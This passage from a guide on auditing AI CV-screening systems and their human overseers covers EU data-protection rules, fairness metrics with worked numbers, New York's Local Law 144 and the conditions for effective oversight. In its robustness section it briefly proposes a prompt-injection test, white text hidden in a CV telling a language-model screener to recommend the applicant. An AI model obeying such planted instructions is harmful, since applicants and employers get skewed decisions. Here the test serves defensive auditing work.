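One person can rarely do both audits well. A system auditor has to know how a model can fail and how many applications it takes to distinguish a real gap between groups from chance. An oversight auditor has to know how to design tests that allow for people reading more carefully when they think someone is watching. Langer and colleagues expect such tests to require people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, who can also recommend improvements to the oversight. Nowik lists lawyers, engineers, data scientists and ethicists as the experts regulators need. That team could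 audit a system, but it would need to add a psychologist before testing recruiters.

Managers who test their own staff have a conflict of interest. The head of recruitment, for example, sets the caseload, so a finding that recruiters have too little time to read CVs would reflect badly on them. They could choose easy test cases, warn the team the day before or blame every missed error on carelessness. The software firm has a similar interest in blaming the recruiters, and the hiring company in blaming the software.

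Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. Before the test begins, the auditor should therefore write down what would count as a failure. It also helps if the auditor reports to someone above the head of recruitment and had no part in installing the system or training its users.

### Data about the people being tested

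An oversight audit produces data about employees, such as how many recommendations each recruiter overrode, how many errors they missed and how long each decision took. The GDPR applies to this data, so the hiring company needs a legal basis for collecting it. Consent is a weak basis because, according to a 2017 opinion on data processing at work by European data protection authorities, employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Legal obligation is also a doubtful basis, because Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not expressly require anyone to test them.

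A private company will usually have to rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for monitoring, and must weigh them against the recruiters' interests. A public body will usually have to rely on its public task. Either may collect only the data necessary for the audit. Collecting decision times is easy to justify, but continuously recording a recruiter's screen is harder. If the monitoring is systematic, the company will probably also need to complete a data protection impact assessment before monitoring starts.

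Workers' representatives should hear about the audit while it can still be changed. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty protects workers who are subject to the system, so it applies more clearly to software that scores recruiters than to software that ranks applicants. National law may go further. In Germany, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical equipment for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) note that the AI Act allows national rules and collective agreements that favour workers.

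The company and the representatives should agree on who will see individual results, how long the company will keep them and what it may use them for. Recruiters should know that tests take place, even if they don't know which cases are tests.

### Reporting by team or by individual

Most questions in an oversight audit are about how the work is arranged, not about individual staff. The hiring company needs only team figures to find out whether caseloads are too high or the screen is confusing. Individual scores are also less reliable than team figures. Suppose 20 equally good recruiters are each tested with ten wrong recommendations, and each has a 70% chance of catching any given one. By chance alone, about three of the 20 will catch five or fewer. A manager who saw the individual scores might discipline those three, although they are as good as their colleagues. The team's result comes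 from 200 cases and would normally fall within about six percentage points of 70%.

Disciplining staff over audit results can also distort what the audit measures. A recruiter who expects a penalty for every missed error can avoid it by overriding more recommendations, including correct ones. Under the GDPR, a company that collected data to improve oversight cannot simply reuse them in a dismissal case, because the new purpose must be compatible with the original one or have its own legal justification.

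The hiring company still has to consider individual performance, because Article 26(2) requires the people it assigns to oversight to be competent. If one recruiter has approved every recommendation within two seconds for months, someone needs to find out why. It would be sensible to send individual results to the recruiter and a trainer, and only team results to managers. Very small teams need extra care, since in a team of two, each person can work out the other's score from the average. The company should also state in advance which findings could lead to someone being removed from oversight work, and offer training and a second test before removing them.

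### The Platform Work Directive

EU law gives some overseers explicit protection. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through digital labour platforms such as delivery apps. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about these workers. The staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the decisions, and the Directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so. The AI Act requires much the same competence and authority but has no equivalent protection.

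Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about automated monitoring and decision-making and review its effects at least every two years, according to the law firm CMS's *From gig to guarantee*. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations. Nowik notes that the Directive does not require an external audit and relies instead on transparency, workers' participation and individual rights of redress. Workers' representatives take part in the review and can call on an expert of their choice, and larger platforms may have to pay for one.

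The hiring company is not a platform, so these rules do not bind it, but it could copy the protection for overseers into its own policy. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty about how member states would do this, so auditors of platforms need to check the national rules.

### When the audit tool is itself high-risk

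A company might buy AI software that scores its overseers, for instance by using clicks and reading times to estimate who approves recommendations without reading the CVs. Point 4(b) of Annex III to the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work. The European Commission's draft guidelines list tools that assess performance or monitor behaviour among the examples under point 4(b), according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

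Software that scores individual recruiters would therefore probably be high-risk. Like CV screening, it profiles people, so it could not use the exemption for systems without significant risk. From December 2027, the scoring tool would need competent overseers of its own. A spreadsheet that counts overrides with a fixed formula is unlikely to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so it should avoid these requirements. Software that reports only on teams is harder to classify, and much would depend on the purpose its provider states.

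Using AI to analyse webcam footage of recruiters may also be illegal, because the Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The draft guidelines treat drowsiness as a physical state rather than an emotion, but an example about smart watches includes boredom among the emotions. On this reading, software could be allowed to detect that recruiters are tired but not that they are bored. Langer and colleagues doubt that the distinction is so clear, because fatigue can also be a symptom of depression. Auditors can avoid the issue by measuring whether recruiters catch errors instead of analysing their faces.

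### Using sensitive data to look for bias: Article 4a

An auditor usually needs data on people's ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of this data because ethnicity is one of its *special categories*, along with health, religion and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not special categories, so the hiring company can compare outcomes for women and men on an ordinary legal basis.

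Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus inserted in July 2026, contains an exception. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 4a(1), these providers may use special categories as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 requires them to look for. They must meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, would not be effective.
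- (b) Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect security and privacy, including *pseudonymisation*, which replaces names with codes.
- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
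- (f) The provider's records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Under condition (d), the hiring company and the software firm cannot pool their applicants' ethnicity data, but each can calculate error rates and send the other the totals. Article 4a does not specify whether an outside auditor who works on the company's instructions counts as another party. The cautious solution is for the auditor to write the analysis and for authorised employees to run it and give the auditor only the totals.

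Article 4a(2) extends the permission, under the same six conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. It also doesn't require applicants to reveal their ethnicity, so the hiring company may be allowed to use ethnicity data but not have any.

The Commission's original proposal required only that the processing be "necessary". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EDPS asked lawmakers to keep the stricter standard, which the final text does. They also stressed that the GDPR's conditions apply in full and that data protection authorities have the main responsibility for supervision.

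The European Disability Forum objects that organisations can use sensitive data without consent and largely decide for themselves when this is necessary. It warns in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that a ban on reuse achieves little if nobody checks compliance. The EDPB and EDPS accept that the processing carries risks but point out that undetected bias can harm many more people. Both concerns are reasonable, and they make the written justification under condition (f) especially important, because an authority can check it later.

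### Whether Article 4a covers overseers' decisions

Article 4a clearly covers statistical bias in a system's outputs. It is less clear whether the hiring company may use applicants' ethnicity to check whether its recruiters override the system's "invite" recommendations more often for minority applicants. No authority or scholar appears to have settled this.

Several arguments favour a narrow reading. Article 4a(1) refers to the duties in Article 10, which concern data sets. The EDPB and EDPS write about bias in AI systems and want exceptions to the GDPR's prohibition kept narrow. Deman (2026) argues in a thesis that the Act is best understood as product-safety regulation and that it treats bias as a concept from computer science. On that view, a recruiter's prejudice would be a matter for discrimination law.

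The argument for a broader reading is that Article 4a(2) does not require the bias to originate in the system. Recital 9 of the amending regulation, part of its explanatory introduction, says that harmful biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers", and recruiters act for the deployer. This argument is strongest if the system learns from recruiters' decisions, because Article 4a(2) specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. It is much weaker if the recruiters' prejudices never feed back into the system.

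The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), the guidelines will cover bias detection, and they could clarify the point. Meanwhile, the hiring company can test its recruiters with fictitious applications that differ only in names suggesting a particular ethnic background. This avoids the question because the test uses no real applicant's ethnicity. But having this option also makes it harder for the company to argue that it strictly needs real ethnicity data to test recruiters. Fictitious applications cannot show how real applicants have fared, and a company that wants to find out should first consult its data protection authority.

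## Auditing the system: data, performance and statistical bias

A system audit has six steps: identify the system's purpose and the groups it affects, examine the data, test performance on new cases, compare results across groups, test robustness, and report. Galdon Clavell's checklist for the EDPB covers all of them. It dates from January 2023, before the AI Act became law, and does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position. Most of its legal references are to the GDPR, so an auditor also has to check the provider's records against Articles 10 and 15 of the Act.

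### Purpose and affected groups

The auditor begins with a *model card*, a summary of the system's version, supplier, purpose, data, method, outputs and known effects on different groups. It also covers matters outside the model, such as what people contribute to the decision and how an applicant can have a result reviewed. The auditor uses the card to draft a *system map* showing how the model, the software around it and the decision process fit together. The developers then correct the map.

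The stated purpose has to be precise enough that an auditor can tell when the system fails to meet it. "Supports better hiring" is too vague to test. If the provider instead states that the system recommends an interview for every applicant who meets the job's written requirements, an auditor can judge whether each recommendation is right or wrong.

The auditor should choose which groups to compare before seeing any results. For CV screening, these would include groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity, combinations such as older women, and groups specific to the task, such as applicants with foreign degrees. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that give the most flattering figures.

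### Origin, coverage and labels of the data

The provider should be able to say where each data set came from, who collected it and why. The auditor then compares the people in the data with the people the system is supposed to serve. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) makes this comparison in an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts use a commercial platform to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's active labour force but did not appear in any of the roughly 497,000 records. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when cleaning the data. Comparing selection rates within the records would not have revealed the problem, because no rate can be calculated for a group with no records.

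Labels are the answers a model learns from. If the label for each old CV is "a recruiter invited this person", the model learns to imitate past recruiters, including their prejudices. If the label is "stayed in the job for a year", it exists only for people the company hired. An auditor should find out what the label records and have experienced recruiters reread a sample of the labelled CVs.

The auditor also looks for *proxies*, which are data that seem neutral but reveal which group a person belongs to. A postcode can indicate ethnicity, for example, so deleting the ethnicity column does not prevent a model from treating ethnic groups differently.

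The checklist traces bias through eight transitions, from the world to the data, through the model, and back to the world. The last two, from predictions to decisions and from decisions to the world, lie beyond the model. For these, it lists automation bias and *deployment bias*, which both belong in an oversight audit. Deployment bias arises when people use a system differently from how its developers intended.

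### Performance on data the system has not seen

A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so the auditor tests the model on cases it wasn't trained on. No applicant should appear in both the training and test data. Recent applications for the hiring company's own vacancies make the best test, because the provider's test data may come from other employers or an earlier job market.

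To score the system, the auditor needs a *reference judgement*, the best available answer to what the right decision was. Two experienced recruiters could assess each application independently, without seeing the system's recommendation, and a third could settle disagreements. The sample has to include applicants the system rejected, or the audit will miss its wrong rejections. The auditor should also report how often the two recruiters disagreed, because if they disagreed on a fifth of the CVs, a difference of two percentage points between two systems would be weak evidence that one is better.

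Suppose the auditor tests the CV-screening system on 1,000 applications from two groups, A and B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, system says "invite" | 270 | 160 | 430 |
| Qualified, system says "reject" | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Unqualified, system says "invite" | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Unqualified, system says "reject" | 270 | 180 | 450 |

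The system is right in 430 + 450 = 880 cases, so its *accuracy* is 88%. That figure needs to be compared with the accuracy of a system that rejects everyone, which would be 50% here because half of the applicants are qualified. If only 5% were qualified, the same system would be 95% accurate but still useless.

### Comparing the groups

Accuracy also hides which mistakes the system makes and who bears them. The auditor therefore calculates several measures for each group:

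| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Invited ÷ all applicants | 300 ÷ 600 = 50% | 180 ÷ 400 = 45% |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1.00 | 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90 |
| False negative rate | Qualified but rejected ÷ all qualified | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified but invited ÷ all unqualified | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
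| Precision | Qualified and invited ÷ all invited | 270 ÷ 300 = 90% | 160 ÷ 180 = 89% |

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick and colleagues point out that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. EU law has no equivalent threshold. The system passes with a ratio of 0.90, yet it misses qualified people in group B twice as often as those in group A.

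More errors could improve the impact ratio. If the system invited 40 unqualified people from group B instead of 20, the group's selection rate would rise to 50% and the ratio to a perfect 1.00, but the system would still reject the same 40 qualified people.

The auditor also has to ask whether chance could explain a gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard test for two rates, s₁ and s₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people:

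z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the rate for both groups together. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in 20. For the selection rates in the example, z is about 1.5, so the gap of five points could easily be due to chance. For the false negative rates, where n counts only qualified applicants, z is about 3.2. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would therefore miss good evidence of unequal errors.

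### Why fairness measures can conflict

Each measure corresponds to a different idea of fairness. *Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates. *Equalised odds* requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision, so that an invited applicant is equally likely to be qualified in every group. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) notes that a system generally cannot satisfy all of these when groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of qualified applicants.

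Suppose that only 120 of the 400 applicants in group B were qualified. A system that made no mistakes would invite 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. Equalising the selection rates by inviting more of group B would mean inviting at least 80 unqualified people. A system with false negative and false positive rates of 10% in both groups would satisfy equalised odds, but its impact ratio would be 0.68 and its precision would be 90% in group A and 79% in group B.

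In the original example, half of each group is qualified, so the measures do not conflict. If the system recognised 20 more of the qualified applicants in group B, all five measures would be equal across the groups. A provider therefore could not excuse the gap by saying fairness measures are incompatible.

When they do conflict, the choice depends on which mistake does more harm. In CV screening, a false negative denies a qualified applicant an opportunity, while a recruiter can still turn down someone the system wrongly recommended. In fraud detection, a false positive may do more harm because it puts an innocent person under suspicion. But error rates are only as reliable as the reference judgement. If the recruiters who supplied it undervalued foreign degrees, the system could reproduce their mistake and still appear to have equal error rates. Selection rates don't depend on anyone's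 view of who is qualified, so they are worth reporting as well.

### Robustness

A robust system gives nearly the same result when something irrelevant changes. The auditor can submit the same CV twice, save it in another format, switch to a two-column layout or replace words with synonyms, and count how often the recommendation changes. The checklist also calls for testing extreme cases and unfamiliar conditions. For a system built on a language model, the auditor should try hiding an instruction in the CV, such as white text telling the system to recommend the applicant.

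The same method can reveal discrimination. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes keeping every job-relevant attribute fixed and varying only the attribute being tested. An auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the applicant captained "the rowing team" or "the women's rowing team". Reuters reported in 2018 that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's".

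If the recommendation changes within many such pairs, the cause is clear. But a system that treats every pair identically may still have unequal error rates. For example, it might miss qualified people in group B because they describe their experience in words that were rare in its training data. Paired tests therefore supplement the group comparison but cannot replace it.

The checklist recommends an optional *adversarial audit* for high-risk systems already in use. The auditor collects evidence from outside, for instance by interviewing users or creating fake profiles, and can then check whether the provider's information was accurate and complete.

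### Reporting the results

The checklist calls for an internal report on the problems and possible remedies, a public report on the system, methods and improvements, and periodic reports on later audits. The public report must also propose when to repeat the audit and which measures to use. The internal and public reports on the CV-screening system should both give the counts behind each percentage, the software version, the dates of the data and the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

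Galdon Clavell expects AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, to propose solutions, monitor their implementation and report on the results. This makes the audit more useful, but the auditor then assesses their own advice. A company could avoid this problem by having a different auditor carry out the next audit.

The Barcelona audit shows why audits should be repeated. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, without any documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Shortlisting rates for both groups roughly halved over the same period, so Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the process had become fairer or just more competitive.

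### European standards on bias and data

In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues argue that the Act's lack of quantified fairness measures creates a liability risk that would deter investment. They propose industry standards and a public dashboard of fairness figures. Common definitions would also help, as their own table shows. It defines equalised odds by the true positive rate and the false negative rate, which always add up to 100%, so the second gives no new information. The usual definition, which Deman gives, uses the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

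Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on managing bias (prEN 18283) and another on the quality and governance of data sets (prEN 18284). Both were still drafts at the end of 2025, as the prefix "pr" indicates. A finished standard gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Auditors should therefore check the status of both standards when they plan an audit. They can use a draft as a source of tests if they name the version, but following it does not prove compliance with the Act.

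### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has the best-documented mandatory bias audit. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For tools that select or classify people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor must also state how many people's category is unknown, and may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum impact ratio.

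Small groups make the ratios unstable. In the DCWP's worked example of a selection tool, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.80. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates a *scoring rate*, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But few employers interview exactly the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 from each group score above the median, but the top 20 consists of 16 men and four women. The official impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. In *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023), Filippi and colleagues conclude that the median measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences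 elsewhere in the range of scores.

#### What researchers and the State Comptroller found

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the impact ratios in those reports were above 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. These findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

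Missing data make even good impact ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. They calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all those applicants belonged to it. Suppose another 60 people in the CV-screening example had not stated their group. If all 60 belonged to group B and the system rejected them, the group's selection rate would be 180 ÷ 460 = 39% and its impact ratio 0.78. If the system invited them all, the ratio would be 1.04. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

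Some audits contained little evidence about real applicants. The rules allow artificial test data if there are too few real records, and about one report in six used such data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit.

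The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff tested the city's complaints hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

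#### How an employer can fall outside the law

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the DCWP's rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If the hiring company were in New York, it could avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters read every CV and treat the recommendation as one factor among several.

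Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. Two companies could use the same tool and have different obligations because they describe their recruiters' work differently. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer's claim that the law doesn't apply might be true, but the law requires no evidence for it, and checking it would take an oversight audit.

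### What a bias audit of this kind cannot see

In the CV-screening example, an audit under Local Law 144 would report an impact ratio of 0.90. It would not show that the system misses 20% of qualified applicants in group B, because the required figures do not cover who was qualified. The figures also leave out age and disability.

Pooling results across jobs can hide bias in particular ones. Bommasani and colleagues studied about four million applications to 1,746 positions, screened by pymetrics, a company whose models assess how applicants play online games. Across all positions, every racial group had an impact ratio above 0.80. When the researchers examined positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of those with enough data. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. The researchers had adjusted for making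 several hundred comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Most applicants had not stated their race, but the finding is strong enough that auditors should report results for each type of job as well as the total.

An audit of outcomes can also miss how an employer obtained them. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an undated article on the OECD's AI website that draws on an audit company's material, gives the example of an employer that adjusts scores by group after the model produces them. The results look balanced, although US federal law prohibits such adjustments. An auditor would need to examine the procedure or the original scores to notice the adjustment.

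An auditor also cannot always separate the tool's effects from those of the people using it. The DCWP allows selection rates to count people who "move forward in the hiring process", which may reflect a recruiter's decision. In the Barcelona audit, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The audit could not establish whether the platform or the analysts had caused this gap, because the supplier did not disclose how the platform matched candidates to jobs and the analysts kept no record of their search terms. The data also did not include candidates' qualifications, and differences in these may explain part of the gap.

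The CV-screening example avoids this difficulty because it uses only the recommendations, which include 70 wrong rejections and 50 wrong invitations. The recruiters determine how many of these mistakes affect the applicants.

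## Auditing the conditions of oversight: competence, authority, time and information

Before testing how many of the system's errors the recruiters catch, an oversight auditor should find out whether they are able to catch any. This half of the audit relies on documents, interviews and observation. It costs less than a test, and it can explain a bad test result. Recruiters who miss errors because they are short of time need a different remedy from those who don't know what the system gets wrong.

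Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk. From this they derive four conditions that an overseer must meet:

- *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when;
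- *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*, the wish to do the job properly.

An overseer is effective only if he or she meets all four conditions. The first three are also the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility, so a company that gives its recruiters no power, knowledge or chance to concentrate cannot fairly blame them for the errors they miss. Each condition is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough in a given workplace. They also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and link each to the conditions it affects. Training is the only factor they link to all four. They base these links on reasoning and earlier research, and accept that some need testing.

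Competence is not on the list because it largely means knowing what to do and being able to do it. An auditor still has to record evidence of competence because Article 26(2) of the AI Act names it.

Documents show how oversight is supposed to work, and the auditor needs to compare them with what recruiters say and do. A manual may give recruiters full authority to override, while recruiters interviewed without their manager say they always ask permission first. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests going through a decision with an overseer and noting what they see on the screen.

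### Power to change the outcome

A recruiter has no causal power if clicking "override" changes nothing. An auditor can check this by following several overrides from the log to the letters applicants received. If a manager routinely restores the system's recommendation, the recruiters have only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Sterz and colleagues' own examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace where the overseer's actions are ignored by default.

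Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. An auditor should be suspicious of unattractive options too. They note that people who have to justify every override in writing may accept a wrong output because they doubt their explanation would be good enough.

The auditor should also ask recruiters to carry out an override in a test account, because some may never have learned how. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system.

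Overseers with formal authority may be too afraid to use it. The EDPS advises that they can act freely only if they do not expect their employer to punish them, openly or otherwise, for an override. An auditor can ask the recruiter when they last overrode a recommendation, how their manager reacted, and what happened if the override turned out to be mistaken. The auditor could be satisfied if the authority is in writing, the log contains overrides that took effect, and recruiters and managers give similar answers.

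A committee can appear to provide oversight without having the authority to do so. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, and minutes of its meetings would have looked like evidence of oversight, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

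Finally, the auditor should find out who can stop the whole system and what would happen next. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, calls in its guide to human oversight for a way to deactivate a system immediately, and mentions a continuity plan for restoring the process it supports. If the hiring company has no procedure for handling applications by hand, its managers will be reluctant to use a stop button even when they should. AESIA also usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect. If rejection letters go out automatically at six o'clock, a recruiter who reaches the application the next morning is too late to stop the letter.

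### Knowledge of the system and the case

Recruiters need to know how the system tends to fail. An auditor can ask them which qualified applicants the system is most likely to reject. In the worked example, the answer is those in group B. If nobody can answer, the results of the system audit have not reached the recruiters. The auditor can also show recruiters a few past recommendations and ask what information the system used and what it could have misread. Their answers are better evidence of competence than a training certificate, although they don't show that the recruiters would notice an error during ordinary work.

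The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests asking whether overseers have a basic knowledge of statistics and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. The answer to the second question may change over time, because a recruiter who joined after the company introduced the system may never have chosen candidates without it. Where nobody can master both the subject and the technology, the authority proposes a team that combines the two kinds of expertise. The auditor should then check how often the team members consult each other.

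The EDPS recommends that training include real examples of system failures and explain how to respond to them and which kind of mistake does more harm. AESIA adds that trainers should test people's understanding, especially of new versions of the system. Requiring every recruiter to play a short video to the end would produce complete attendance records without meeting any of these aims. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges reportedly lacked the training to interpret scores from EPV-R, a tool for assessing the risk of severe partner violence. According to the EDPS, some followed the tool's recommendations uncritically.

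Overseers learn about an individual case mostly from what the screen shows them. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, although the input can matter just as much. A recruiter who sees only a score and a summary cannot notice that the system has misread the CV. Overseers may also need information that the system lacks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an empty address field, which an algorithm may treat as suspicious when it is empty because the person has a protected address. The auditor should check whether recruiters can correct or add to the data, or contact the applicant.

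The order and appearance of information matter too. A score shown in red suggests that something is wrong before anyone has read the file, and a score of 0.5 with no explanation conveys very little. But explanations can mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An auditor should therefore not assume that recruiters can judge the output just because it comes with an explanation.

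### Time to read each case

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure mainly as a threat to knowledge, since people cannot know what they have had no time to read. The basic calculation is simple:

time per case = (working time − time for other tasks) ÷ number of cases

Suppose each recruiter reviews 200 applications in a seven-hour day, which leaves 2.1 minutes per application. If meetings and email take 45 minutes, that falls to 1.9 minutes. If the recruiter also overrides 20 recommendations and spends five minutes explaining each, it falls to 1.4 minutes. Every override reduces the time for the other applications, so recruiters who want to finish on time have a reason to agree with the system.

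The auditor then needs to know how long a proper review takes, and could find out by timing experienced recruiters as they review a sample of applications with no target to meet. If they typically needed four minutes each, 200 applications would take 800 minutes, more than twice the 375 minutes available. The company would have to employ more recruiters or give each of them no more than about 90 applications a day.

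No official figure can replace this measurement. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal amount of time, because it depends on the context, and recommends asking about average daily caseloads and any minimum target. The EDPS gives the example that deciding whether a driver is breaking the law takes longer than checking that a photograph shows someone driving.

An average can also hide days with too little time for review. A recruiter who reviews 300 applications on Monday and 100 on Tuesday averages 200 a day, but has only 84 seconds for each application on Monday, even without meetings. The auditor should ask for daily figures per recruiter, including days when colleagues were absent.

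Software could reduce the caseload by selecting which recommendations need review, as Sterz and colleagues suggest for hiring. This selection becomes part of the oversight, so an auditor has to examine the applications not selected for review.

### Attention and self-control

A recruiter with enough authority, knowledge and time may still be unable to concentrate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, and argue that oversight then fails whatever the person's abilities. Reliable systems make inattention more likely, because people check less after months of finding no errors. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness".

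The auditor can look at shift lengths, breaks and the time taken per decision at different hours. If the typical decision takes two minutes in the morning and 40 seconds in the late afternoon, tiredness is a plausible cause, although the afternoon's applications may be easier. The auditor should also observe staff at the end of the day. Sham safeguards against tiredness are easy to recognise, such as a "Have you checked this carefully?" pop-up where everyone clicks "yes" without reading it, or breaks that the company's rules allow but the caseload makes impossible.

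Better evidence would be that the work itself gives people a reason to stay alert. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having overseers make some decisions without the algorithm, and adding randomly chosen cases to those the algorithm has flagged. It also suggests varying how results appear on the screen, but warns that this could itself change decisions, so the company must make sure it treats applicants equally. Recruiters who never learn whether their decisions were right have little reason to check carefully, and some people in badly designed jobs override outputs merely to feel needed, as Sterz and colleagues note.

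Designing an oversight job includes deciding how to supervise the overseers. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American investigators found that Uber had also not done enough to ensure that its drivers kept watching the road. An auditor who finds an inattentive recruiter should likewise check whether the company does enough to keep its recruiters attentive.

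### Intentions and incentives

An auditor can examine what the company rewards, but cannot observe intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a common conflict in recruitment, where a hiring manager is supposed to invite only the strongest candidates but, as an overseer, may have to correct unfairness by inviting candidates who appear weaker. The auditor should check which of these duties appears in the person's targets, bonus and performance review.

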